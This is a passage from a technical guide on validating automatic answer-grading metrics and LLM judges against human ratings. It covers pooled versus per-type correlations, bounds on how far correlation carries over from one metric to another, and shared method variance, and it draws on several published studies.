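Pooling can also make a good metric look poor. Suppose people rate four short answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four long answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. A metric scores the short ones 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and the long ones 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It orders the answers perfectly within each type, but the pooled correlation is 0.35 because the metric scores the long answers lower than the short ones and people don't.

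A metric can even get a high pooled correlation without using the answers. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an average human rating of 4, and half are hard, with an average of 2, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 1. A metric that outputs 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one has a pooled correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Within either half its score is constant, so it has no correlation with the ratings.

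These are related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) gives the classic medical case, where a treatment has a better survival rate than the alternative among men and among women, but a worse one among all patients. Colin Blyth named the paradox in 1972 after Edward Simpson, who had described it in 1951.

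### A real case from questions about sound

In *AURA Score*, Dixit, Deshmukh and Raj (2025) collected human ratings of about 10,000 answers to questions about audio clips, such as whether a dog is barking. Four models wrote the answers, and five people marked each one correct or incorrect. The researchers computed separate Pearson correlations for yes-or-no questions, one-word questions, and the remaining answers, which they split into three equal groups by length.

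| Metric | Yes or no | One word | Short | Medium | Long | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| FENSE (similarity of sentence vectors) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LLM judge | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| AURA (LLM judge plus a check against the audio) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

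Of the eight metrics that don't use an LLM, FENSE had the highest correlation on four of the five question types, although its lead on long answers was negligible. When the types were pooled, it had the lowest correlation of the eight. Its pooled correlation is lower than its correlation on any one type, so the pooled figure can't be an average of the five. The most likely cause is that FENSE's average score differs between types in a way that the average human rating doesn't, as in the example with the correlation of 0.35. Dixit and colleagues call METEOR the best existing metric, but that is true only of the pooled column.

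Pooling also affected the choice of prompt for the judge. The pooled correlation rose from 0.580 with the baseline prompt to 0.621 with a prompt containing three worked examples, and the paper reports steady improvement. The gain came from yes-or-no questions (0.577 to 0.763) and one-word questions (0.646 to 0.724). The correlation fell from 0.438 to 0.391 on short answers and from 0.466 to 0.406 on long ones. A developer whose users mostly ask for explanations would have been better off with the baseline prompt.

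### Soh and Zhao's sixteen answer types

Soh and Zhao (2024), in *A Step Towards Mixture of Grader*, proposed that researchers stop looking for one metric that suits every question. They tested eight automatic metrics on 359 items, each with a question, a reference ("gold") answer, an attempted answer and a score between 0 and 1. The items covered 16 answer types, including single characters, numbers, names, code snippets, lists and essays.

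The metrics were exact match, token F1, token recall, BLEU, ROUGE-L, Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other), cosine similarity of word-frequency vectors, and PEDANTS, a small trained classifier. Many correlated highly with one another, and token F1 resembled most of the rest. PEDANTS had the highest correlation with the item scores (0.77) and the smallest average distance from them.

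The metrics ranked differently when Soh and Zhao computed the correlation separately for each answer type. Exact match correlated strongly with human ratings on single words, numbers, names, lists and formulas, but weakly on sentences, paragraphs and essays. Token F1 was slightly weaker than exact match on the short types and stronger on the longer ones. PEDANTS was worse than exact match on short answers but better on essays and long paragraphs, which is why its overall correlation was higher.

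Their proposed "mixture of graders" would first classify each question and its reference answer into a type, then apply the metric that works best for that type. They left building the classifier and the table that assigns metrics to types for future work.

The study's main weakness is that no person rated anything. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, wrote the questions, the reference answers and the attempts, and gave the "human-like" scores. It gave 0.8 to "Pariss" as the capital of France and 0.9 to "William Shakespear", both reasonable marks, but a person might have given 0 or 1. The 0.77 is therefore a correlation between two automatic metrics (the section on collecting human ratings explains the problem with such substitutes). PEDANTS may also have had an advantage, because its developers trained it partly on labels from GPT-4, another OpenAI model.

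The correlations for single types are also imprecise. With 359 items and 16 types, the average type has about 22 items. By the Fisher approximation, a correlation of 0.77 over 22 items has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.90, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 over all 359. The types were uneven in size, so some intervals must be wider. For a type with eight items, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.14 to 0.96.

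Choosing the best of eight metrics on so few items adds a bias. Suppose all eight had a true correlation of 0.60 on some question type. If their sampling errors were independent, the best one on 22 items would show a correlation of about 0.77 on average, and the researcher would choose it as the grader for that type because of luck. Similar metrics have similar errors, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would still favor the mixture over any single metric until someone tested both on new items.

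### How PEDANTS uses the question type

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) is a simple form of choosing the grader by question type. It adapts seven rules from those that quiz organisers use to decide whether a contestant's answer counts. One accepts well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.

Two small classifiers first estimate the question type (who, why, how, what, when, where or which) and the rule that applies. A third combines these estimates with the words of the question and both answers, and token F1, precision and recall, to decide whether the answer is correct. It can therefore judge two answers differently even when they have the same F1. For example, "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", as does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". "Joseph Biden" should pass because it names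 the same person, but "2021" should fail if the question asked for a date.

Unlike Soh and Zhao, Li and colleagues tested their metric against people, on eight datasets. Exact match, token F1 and BERTScore agreed with human verdicts between 25% and 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. Exact match and F1 did well on two sets of short factual questions and badly where answers were phrases or sentences. PEDANTS was much more stable, though GPT-4 was the most reliable overall. For 10,000 answers, PEDANTS took one minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. However, PEDANTS has a limited vocabulary and can't match near-synonyms such as "cold" and "chilly" if those words were missing from its training data.

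### Xian and colleagues' long answers

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open models, answer questions from three datasets. People rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. Of these, 343 were responses to ambiguous factual questions with several valid answers (ASQA), 1,386 to open-ended questions that users posted on Yahoo! Answers (ANTIQUE), and 350 to factual questions about recent Wikipedia pages (WikiEval).

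The paper reports these Spearman correlations in a row labelled "Average". The two judges are versions of GPT-4, one with a coarse prompt and one with finer-grained instructions.

| Metric | WikiEval (factual) | ANTIQUE (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4 judge, coarse | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 judge, fine-grained | 0.49 | 0.85 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore did at least as well as the judges on the factual questions but failed on the open-ended ones. Xian and colleagues explain that a reference can capture the answer to a closed factual question, whereas a good reply to a request for advice may share few words with the reference. Validating only on WikiEval would therefore have supported using ROUGE-L, even though it failed on ANTIQUE.

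#### The row labelled "Average"

The same paper lists a separate correlation for each of the seven models' answers, and on ANTIQUE the "Average" row isn't the mean of those seven figures:

| Metric on ANTIQUE | Lowest and highest of the seven | Mean of the seven | "Average" row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.14 to 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4 judge, coarse | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
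| GPT-4 judge, fine-grained | 0.55 to 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

For BERTScore and both judges, the "Average" figure lies outside the range of the seven models' figures, so it can't be a weighted average of them. The paper says that it computed correlations across the entire dataset, so the row probably comes from pooling all seven models' answers. The pooled figure would then reflect differences between models as well as differences between one model's answers. Pooling would raise the correlation for a judge that gives the stronger models higher scores and lower it for a metric that gives them lower scores. BERTScore may be such a metric, because its scores dropped as answers got longer.

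A reader who takes the row for a mean will draw three wrong conclusions. The first is that BERTScore gives bad answers higher scores, when among answers from one model its scores are almost unrelated to the human ratings. The second is that the coarse judge is excellent, at 0.83, when someone using it to find a single system's weak answers should expect something nearer 0.61. The third is that the finer-grained instructions add only 0.02, when within a model they add 0.10.

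The choice can also reverse a ranking. On ASQA, exact match checks for short reference answers inside the long answer. Its mean correlation over the seven models is 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the judge GPT-4o. In the "Average" row, GPT-4o leads with 0.420 to 0.414. The two calculations differ by less than 0.04 for every metric on WikiEval, so someone who checks only that dataset could easily miss the problem.

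#### The six question types

Xian and colleagues also sorted the ANTIQUE questions into six types and computed Kendall's tau for each. ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated negatively with human ratings, and the LLM judges did far better. All the metrics did poorly on evidence-based questions, which depend on precise facts, and on questions about personal experience or recommendations. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 did worse on both types than their own averages. The judges also correlated slightly better with human ratings of informativeness than of correctness, especially on comparison and experience questions. The researchers suggest that LLM judges have difficulty detecting factual errors.

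How much weight these differences can bear depends on the size of each type. The counts of answers are all multiples of seven, which implies that seven models answered each of 198 questions. The last two columns of this table give the 95% interval around an invented Pearson correlation of 0.60, first as if every answer were independent and then as if each question supplied only one data point:

| Question type | Answers | Questions | Interval, counting answers | Interval, counting questions |
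|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 427 | 61 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| Instruction | 357 | 51 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| Evidence-based | 266 | 38 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| Experience | 154 | 22 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.24 to 0.82 |
| Debate | 105 | 15 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| Comparison | 77 | 11 | 0.43 to 0.73 | 0.00 to 0.88 |

The seven answers to each question share its difficulty and reference answer, so the true interval lies somewhere between the two columns. The finding about evidence-based questions is based on 38 questions and is fairly plausible, but the pattern for comparison questions is based on 11 and could easily change with a new sample.

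### Whether exact match is safe on short answers

Studies with human ratings give little support to Soh and Zhao's clearest advice, which was to use exact match for short answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), eight models answered questions whose reference answers were mostly names, places and numbers. Averaged over the models, exact match correlated with human verdicts at 0.22 and token F1 at 0.40. The judge Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.85. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, also found correlations below 0.5 for exact match and F1.

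The conflict probably comes from how the answers were written. In the samples that Soh and Zhao show, the attempts at short questions are as terse as the references ("20" for "30"), but real models often reply in sentences. For one of Ho and colleagues' questions, the reference was "2" and the model replied "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". People marked it correct, but exact match gave it 0. For one of the eight models, no answer in the human-rated sample matched its reference exactly, so exact match was always 0 and its correlation with human ratings was undefined. A rule that picks a metric from only the question and the reference, like the mixture of graders, can't account for how the model writes its answer.

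LLM judges aren't equally good on all short answers either. Ho and colleagues broke down the correlation between Qwen and people by answer type:

| Answer type | Rated answers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 464 | 0.862 |
| Number | 336 | 0.899 |
| Place | 240 | 0.771 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.862 |
| Job | 72 | 0.352 |
| Date | 16 | 1.000 |

The perfect correlation for dates comes from two questions with eight answers each, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The correlation of 0.352 for jobs comes from nine questions. Even if all 72 answers were independent, its confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.54, which is still clearly below the figures for names and numbers. The judge, Qwen, was more lenient than people. For example, when the reference was "actor" and the reply listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer, Qwen accepted it and the human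 rater did not. A clause in the rubric about correct answers with wrong additions might fix this more easily than a new metric.

Only one person rated each answer, so there is no human–human correlation for job questions. People might disagree about these answers too, which would lower the ceiling on a metric's correlation with human ratings for that type. The ceiling should therefore be estimated separately for each question type, as the correlation is.

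### Tests of matching the grader to the question

Researchers adapted metrics to question types well before LLM judges came into use. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, pointed out that "has an impact on people" and "has no impact on people" overlap almost completely but give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Their version of ROUGE-L added a bonus when the answer's yes-or-no label matched the reference answer's, and another for each correct entity (such as a name, date or duration). On 2,500 answers, it raised the item-level correlation with human ratings from 0.493 to 0.540 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.491 to 0.620 on entity questions.

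The same change to BLEU helped on single answers but lowered its correlation over whole sets of answers on yes-or-no questions, from 0.571 to 0.536. The correlation between Yang and colleagues' two raters was between 0.87 and 0.91 for every question type, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the metrics did worse on some types.

Recent benchmarks often use a simple rule to grade some answers and an LLM to grade the rest. The share of answers a rule can handle depends on the question type. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, rules extracted an answer from 74.1% of the runs on questions with integer answers, and their verdicts on those runs matched a GPT-5 judge's 99.31% of the time. In *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can gain olympiad-level skill from textbooks, the rules accepted only 739 of the 2,492 answers that the full procedure accepted. The LLM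 accepted the others, which included rearranged equations, intervals in a different notation and numbers within tolerance. Both checks compare a rule with a model rather than with people, but they show where a rule is too strict.

The closest test of choosing the grader item by item is *Who Judges the Judge?* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). They had ten LLM judges score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, they trained a model to predict from features of the text, such as length, complexity and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to the human one. For each item, the system then averaged the scores of the judges predicted most likely to be close, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

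This changing jury's scores for whether answers stayed true to the documents had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted average, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. The gain over the fixed weighting is modest. For completeness scores, Li and colleagues also reported results separately for three datasets, which guards against the pooling problem. The jury beat the best single judge by 0.12 on one dataset, 0.07 on another and 0.01 on the third.

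That system chose among LLM judges based on features of the text, not question type. It also needed human ratings for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. *AutoMetrics* (2025) adapts the grader more coarsely, retrieving or generating metrics for each task. The evidence is still indirect for the mixture that Soh and Zhao proposed, which uses exact match for some questions and another method for others.

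Using different metrics for different question types also creates a pooling problem. If exact match grades the short answers and an LLM judge grades the long ones, the two sets of scores have different averages and spreads. A system's overall average then depends on how strict each metric is, and the pooled correlation can be low even if each metric ranks its own answers perfectly. The scores need to be on a common scale, fitted to human ratings, before they are averaged.

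There may be no good automatic grader for open-ended questions. *LFQA-E* (2024) tested 17 automatic metrics on paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions and found that none performed comparably to people. The study covered older judges, so it needs repeating with current ones.

### Steps for a validation by question type

1. Define the types before looking at any scores, using the question and the reference answer. Dixit and colleagues grouped some answers by their own length, so two systems' answers to the same question could fall into different types. Keep the list short. Soh and Zhao's 359 items carried 61 different labels for question type, far too many to analyse. The guidelines in *xVerify* (2025), a tool for checking final answers, are a useful model. They require a strict match for names, places and dates, mathematical equivalence for numbers, and the same meaning for sentences.

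2. Set a minimum number of questions for each type and sample the rare types more heavily to reach it. These are the 95% intervals around an observed Pearson correlation of 0.70:

| Independent answers in the type | Interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

About 100 different questions per type is a reasonable minimum for telling a good metric from a poor one, but it is too few to separate two similar metrics. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), which compares metrics for systems that answer from retrieved documents, had 96 items in total and describes its intervals as substantial. If a type has fewer questions than the minimum, it is better to merge it with a similar type in advance or report it as untested.

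3. Report an interval for every correlation. When several systems answered the same questions, resample whole questions instead of single answers, so that the interval reflects the number of questions. Show the number of questions and answers next to each figure.

4. Report the human–human correlation and the spread of the ratings for each type, since both affect a metric's correlation.

5. If a pooled correlation is necessary, compare it with the correlation of a baseline that gives every answer its type's average human rating. State whether any "average" is a mean of separate correlations or one correlation over all the answers.

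6. Choose the metric for each type on a development set, then test the whole mixture on new questions against the best single metric. A mixture that wins only on the questions used to choose its parts may have won by luck.

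## Why two metrics can agree closely and still miss the human ratings

To avoid collecting more human ratings, developers may test a new metric against an older one that already correlates with them. But the new metric may not correlate with human ratings even if it correlates with the older metric, because correlation isn't transitive.

A column on the Good Morning America website gives an example from baseball. Among New York Yankees players with more than 300 at-bats, those who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but those who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. Base hits include both triples and home runs, so each can rise with the total even when players specialise in one or the other.

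### How much two correlations reveal about the third

Convert the two metrics' scores and the human ratings to standard scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split metric 2 and the human ratings into the part that metric 1 predicts and a remainder:

$$z_2 = r_{12}z_1 + e_2, \qquad z_H = r_{1H}z_1 + e_H$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the metrics and $r_{1H}$ is metric 1's correlation with people. The remainders don't correlate with metric 1, and their variances are $1-r_{12}^2$ and $1-r_{1H}^2$. The correlation between two standard scores is their covariance, so

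$$r_{2H} = r_{12}r_{1H} + \mathrm{Cov}(e_2, e_H)$$

A covariance can't be larger, in either direction, than the product of the two standard deviations. Metric 2's correlation with people therefore lies within

$$r_{12}r_{1H} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{1H}^2)}$$

Portfolio Optimizer's *Correlation Matrix Stress Testing* credits this interval to Stanley and Wang. *A Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality for Triples of Vectors* gives the general condition for a table of numbers to be a possible set of correlations. Every value in the interval meets that condition, so narrowing the interval requires more information.

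Suppose the metrics correlate at 0.9 and metric 1 correlates with people at 0.6. The product is 0.54 and the square root is $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.64}$, or 0.35, so metric 2 may correlate with people anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. If the metrics correlate at 0.8 and metric 1 correlates with people at 0.5, the range is 0.40 ± 0.52, or −0.12 to 0.92. This table gives the range for other values:

| Correlation between the metrics | Metric 1 with people: 0.5 | Metric 1 with people: 0.6 | Metric 1 with people: 0.8 |
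|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.92 | 0.00 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.89 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.88 |

When two metrics correlate at 0.9, 19% of metric 2's variance is still unrelated to metric 1. If metric 1 correlates with human ratings at 0.6, 64% of the variance in those ratings is also unrelated to metric 1. These two remainders may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated, so metric 2's correlation with human ratings can be higher or lower than metric 1's. In Tiwari's experiment, the two judges correlated at 0.531, and LLaMA-3-8B correlated with human ratings at 0.275. Given only those two correlations, the other judge's correlation with human ratings could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.96.

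We can also draw the interval as angles by treating each set of scores as an arrow, with one coordinate for each answer's score minus the average. The correlation between two sets is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The two metrics' correlation of 0.9 is an angle of 26°, and metric 1's correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings is an angle of 53°. Metric 2 must therefore be between 27° and 79° from the human ratings, so its correlation with them is between 0.89 and 0.19. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) uses the same picture to show that two arrows very close to a third must be close to each other, but a correlation of 0.6 isn't close in this sense.

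### When a positive correlation is certain

The lower limit is above zero when $r_{12}r_{1H}$ is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling the term $r_{12}^2r_{1H}^2$ leaves

$$r_{12}^2 + r_{1H}^2 > 1$$

If metric 1 correlates positively with both metric 2 and the human ratings, and the squares of those two correlations sum to more than 1, then metric 2 must also correlate positively with the human ratings. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 are high enough to guarantee this, since their squares sum to 1.17, but 0.8 and 0.5 are not, since their squares sum to 0.89. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above about 0.71 to guarantee it.

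A merely positive correlation with human ratings is a low standard for a metric. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out which pairs of correlations among three variables guarantee a chosen minimum for the third. If metric 1 correlates with human ratings at 0.6, metric 2 must correlate with metric 1 at 0.993 to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 with human ratings. If metric 1 correlates with human ratings at 0.8, a correlation of 0.92 between the metrics is enough.

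The worst case isn't typical. *When is correlation transitive?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that if the three sets of scores are represented as arrows pointing in random directions, the third correlation tends to be positive when the other two are. Random remainders would have a covariance near zero, which would put metric 2's correlation with the human ratings near the middle of its possible range, at 0.54 in the first example. But developers don't pick metrics at random. They often build a new metric to resemble an old one, and the two may share features that people ignore.

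The three correlations must also come from the same answers, since each one depends on the mix of answers.

The interval also holds for Spearman, which is Pearson on ranks. Kendall's tau has a narrower one when there are no ties. If metric 2 and people order a pair of answers differently, metric 1 must differ from one of them on that pair. The discordant pairs between metric 2 and people therefore can't outnumber the other two sets of discordant pairs combined, which gives

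$$\tau_{2H} \ge \tau_{12} + \tau_{1H} - 1$$

In the example with five answers from the first section, metrics A and B had a tau of 0.8 with each other, and A had a tau of 0.6 with the human ratings. B's tau with the human ratings therefore had to be at least 0.4. It was exactly that, because B made both of A's errors and one more. This limit looks loose partly because tau is usually lower than Pearson correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.9 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

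### Metrics that share something people don't weigh

When metrics correlate strongly with one another but weakly with human ratings, it is usually because they respond to the same surface feature. BLEU, ROUGE-L and token F1 all rise with word overlap with the reference. LLM judges may all give higher scores to long answers or polished prose.

Suppose that each answer has a surface score *S* and a quality score *Q*, which are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Both metrics depend mostly on surface, while people's ratings depend only on quality:

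$$M_1 = 0.85S + 0.35Q + \varepsilon_1$$
$$M_2 = 0.85S + 0.35Q + \varepsilon_2$$
$$H = 0.9Q + \varepsilon_H$$

The noise terms are independent of everything else. Their variances are 0.155 for each metric and 0.19 for people, so that *M*₁, *M*₂ and *H* each have a variance of 1. The correlations are then the sums of the products of the weights:

$$r_{12} = 0.85^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.7225 + 0.1225 = 0.845$$
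$$r_{1H} = r_{2H} = 0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.315$$

Surface features account for 86% of the correlation between the metrics and none of their correlation with human ratings. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain why the metrics miss them, since the ratings of two people who rate this way would correlate at 0.9², or 0.81.

Other weights produce the same correlation between the metrics:

| Weight on surface | Weight on quality | Metric–metric correlation | Metric–human correlation |
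|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.845 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.845 | 0.315 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.585 |
| 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.845 | 0.765 |

Someone who had only the metrics' scores could not tell these four cases apart. Adding more metrics with the same weights wouldn't help, since every pair would still correlate at 0.845.

If researchers can identify the surface feature, they can test for its influence without human ratings by comparing only answers with the same value of it, such as answers of equal length. Among answers with equal *S*, the correlation between the metrics in the second row falls from 0.845 to 0.44. For the metrics in the last row, it falls only to 0.82. The result is harder to interpret if longer answers really are better, because holding length fixed then also removes some of the differences in quality.

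#### When surface and quality go together

Many test sets include weak systems whose answers are both clumsy and wrong, so surface and quality correlate. If *S* and *Q* correlate at 0.5, the metrics in the second row correlate with people at 0.61 instead of 0.315, and with each other at 0.88. They could pass validation on such a set and then fail on answers from strong systems, which are polished whether they are good or bad.

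Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, use the term "spurious correlate" for a feature that correlates with human ratings on the evaluation data but not on a carefully built test set. They studied FactCC and DAE, two trained metrics that estimate whether a summary is faithful to its article. The feature they examined was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. DAE had a correlation of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with human ratings.

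Across all pairs of 16 summarisation systems, DAE picked the more faithful system 80% of the time, about as often as density alone did. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, its accuracy was 38%, which is below chance. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric to judge faithfulness while making density hard to recover from its internal representation of the text. This metric was right on 85% of all pairs and 59% of those involving the faithful systems that copied little, which suggests that reliance on density had caused part of the failure.

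### Telling a shared bias from noisy ratings

Two metrics can correlate more strongly with each other than with human ratings without sharing a bias. Suppose two metrics each have a weight of 0.92 on quality and none on surface features, while each human rater has a weight of only 0.5 on quality, with noise making up the rest. The metrics measure quality very well and correlate at about 0.85 with each other, but at only 0.46 with a single rater. That correlation is low because individual ratings are so noisy that two raters correlate at only 0.25.

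Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven of their sets of answers with graded scales. They note that noisy labels or a common offset could produce the same pattern. An offset matters here because they measured agreement with weighted kappa, which, unlike a correlation, is affected when the judges all score consistently higher or lower than people do.

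The human–human correlation helps to separate the two explanations. If metrics and people share only quality, with weights *a* and *b*, the three correlations are *a*², *b*² and *ab*. The metric–human correlation should then equal the square root of the product of the other two, so the ratio

$$\frac{r_{MH}}{\sqrt{r_{MM}\,r_{HH}}}$$

should be 1. This is the attenuation formula from the section on collecting human ratings, with the metric–metric correlation in place of the metric's reliability. The ratio estimates the correlation between what the metrics share and what the raters share. For the metrics with noisy raters, it is 0.46/√(0.845 × 0.25), or 1. For the surface-heavy metrics, it is 0.315/√(0.845 × 0.81), or 0.38.

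For Mukherjee and colleagues' five judges, the ratio is about 0.83 on task quality and 0.58 on linguistic acceptability, a more subjective rubric. All three correlations in the ratio must be averages over pairs. Any bias that people and metrics share counts as quality in the ratio, as it does in the attenuation formula.

### Shared method variance

Psychologists encountered this problem in personality testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as a questionnaire. The method also affects the scores, so two tests can correlate just because they use the same method. Psychologists call this shared method variance.

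In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the *same* trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. A researcher who had only the peer ratings could have mistaken their high correlations for a real link between honesty and courtesy.

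Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods give similar scores for the same trait. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits. To check both, the researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and sets out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. It should meet four conditions:

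1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more highly than scores for different traits from different methods.
3. They also correlate more highly than scores for different traits from the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

They also place reliability and validity on one scale, where agreement between methods is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar and of validity if they are very different. By that standard, the high correlation between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L is close to a measure of reliability.

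#### The matrix applied to text metrics

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carried the matrix over to text metrics. The traits were the four qualities that SummEval's experts rated, and one of the methods was G-Eval, an LLM judge that scored each quality with its own prompt. These are the correlations over 17 summarisation systems between the experts' combined ratings and the scores of the GPT-4 version:

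| Experts' rating | Judge's coherence score | Judge's consistency score | Judge's fluency score | Judge's relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The judge's coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings, so it didn't measure coherence in particular. A validation of the coherence score alone would miss this, because it would report only the 0.65, which looks respectable. The judge's coherence and relevance scores correlated with each other at 0.90, higher than either correlated with any expert rating. Only the consistency score correlated more highly with its own expert rating than with any other judge score or expert rating in the matrix.

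Xiao and colleagues also removed the part of each automatic metric's scores that the four expert ratings could explain, then analysed the remainders. The remainders formed clusters, which suggests that groups of metrics share something the experts' ratings don't capture.

Some of the overlap came from the experts, whose ratings of coherence and relevance were so similar that a statistical model estimated a correlation of 0.86 between the two underlying qualities. The figures also compare whole systems, and a system that is better on one quality is often better on others. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, so that any correlation between them suggests an effect of the measurement method. Factual accuracy and politeness might be suitable traits for evaluating answers to questions. The study had only 17 systems, so small differences between its correlations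 mean little.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe two further limits of the matrix. First, it uses observed correlations. Measurement error lowers these by different amounts, so a noisy score can seem to fail a condition it would otherwise meet. The paper proposes estimating error-free correlations from several measures of each trait and testing each condition statistically. Second, trait and method are not clearly separate. Length is a nuisance when the rubric covers only correctness, but it may be part of the trait when the rubric gives credit for detail.

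### When agreement between metrics counts

Agreement between two metrics is good evidence when their errors have independent sources. If the metrics share nothing except quality, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with quality. Neither can exceed 1, so if the metrics correlate with each other at 0.8, each must correlate with quality at 0.8 or more. Applying this reasoning to the surface-heavy metrics would give each a correlation with quality of √0.845, or 0.92, when it is really 0.35.

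Campbell and Fiske advise making methods as different as possible, with different sources of data, observers in different roles and different scoring procedures. Even then, two metrics may share a source of error. For example, one summary metric might measure word overlap with a reference, and another how many questions a model can answer from the summary. A longer summary would tend to score higher on both.

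LLM judges from different developers or with different designs can still make correlated errors. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' datasets, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar scores came from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On 84 of its most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three LLM judges repeated the same wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would have produced about 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

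Agreement between metrics is also useful once human ratings have shown that the metrics' scores depend on quality. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, used two LLM judges to grade whether answers were correct. Each judge agreed with two human graders at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the graders' agreement with each other. People also disagreed more often on the answers where the judges disagreed, so a team could send those answers to a human grader.

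Even so, the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and they don't disagree on an answer that both get wrong in the same way. A team that uses disagreement to choose answers for human grading should therefore add a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. It also needs to compare the judges with people again when the rubric, the question types or the mix of systems changes, because the earlier ratings show only that the judges agreed with people on the earlier answers.

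## What studies found when they compared metrics with each other and with people

Two metrics can agree closely and both miss what people rated. Three studies measured how large this gap is in practice by comparing metrics with one another, metrics with human ratings, and human ratings with other human ratings. One study covers older metrics, and the other two cover LLM judges.

### Older metrics on nine datasets

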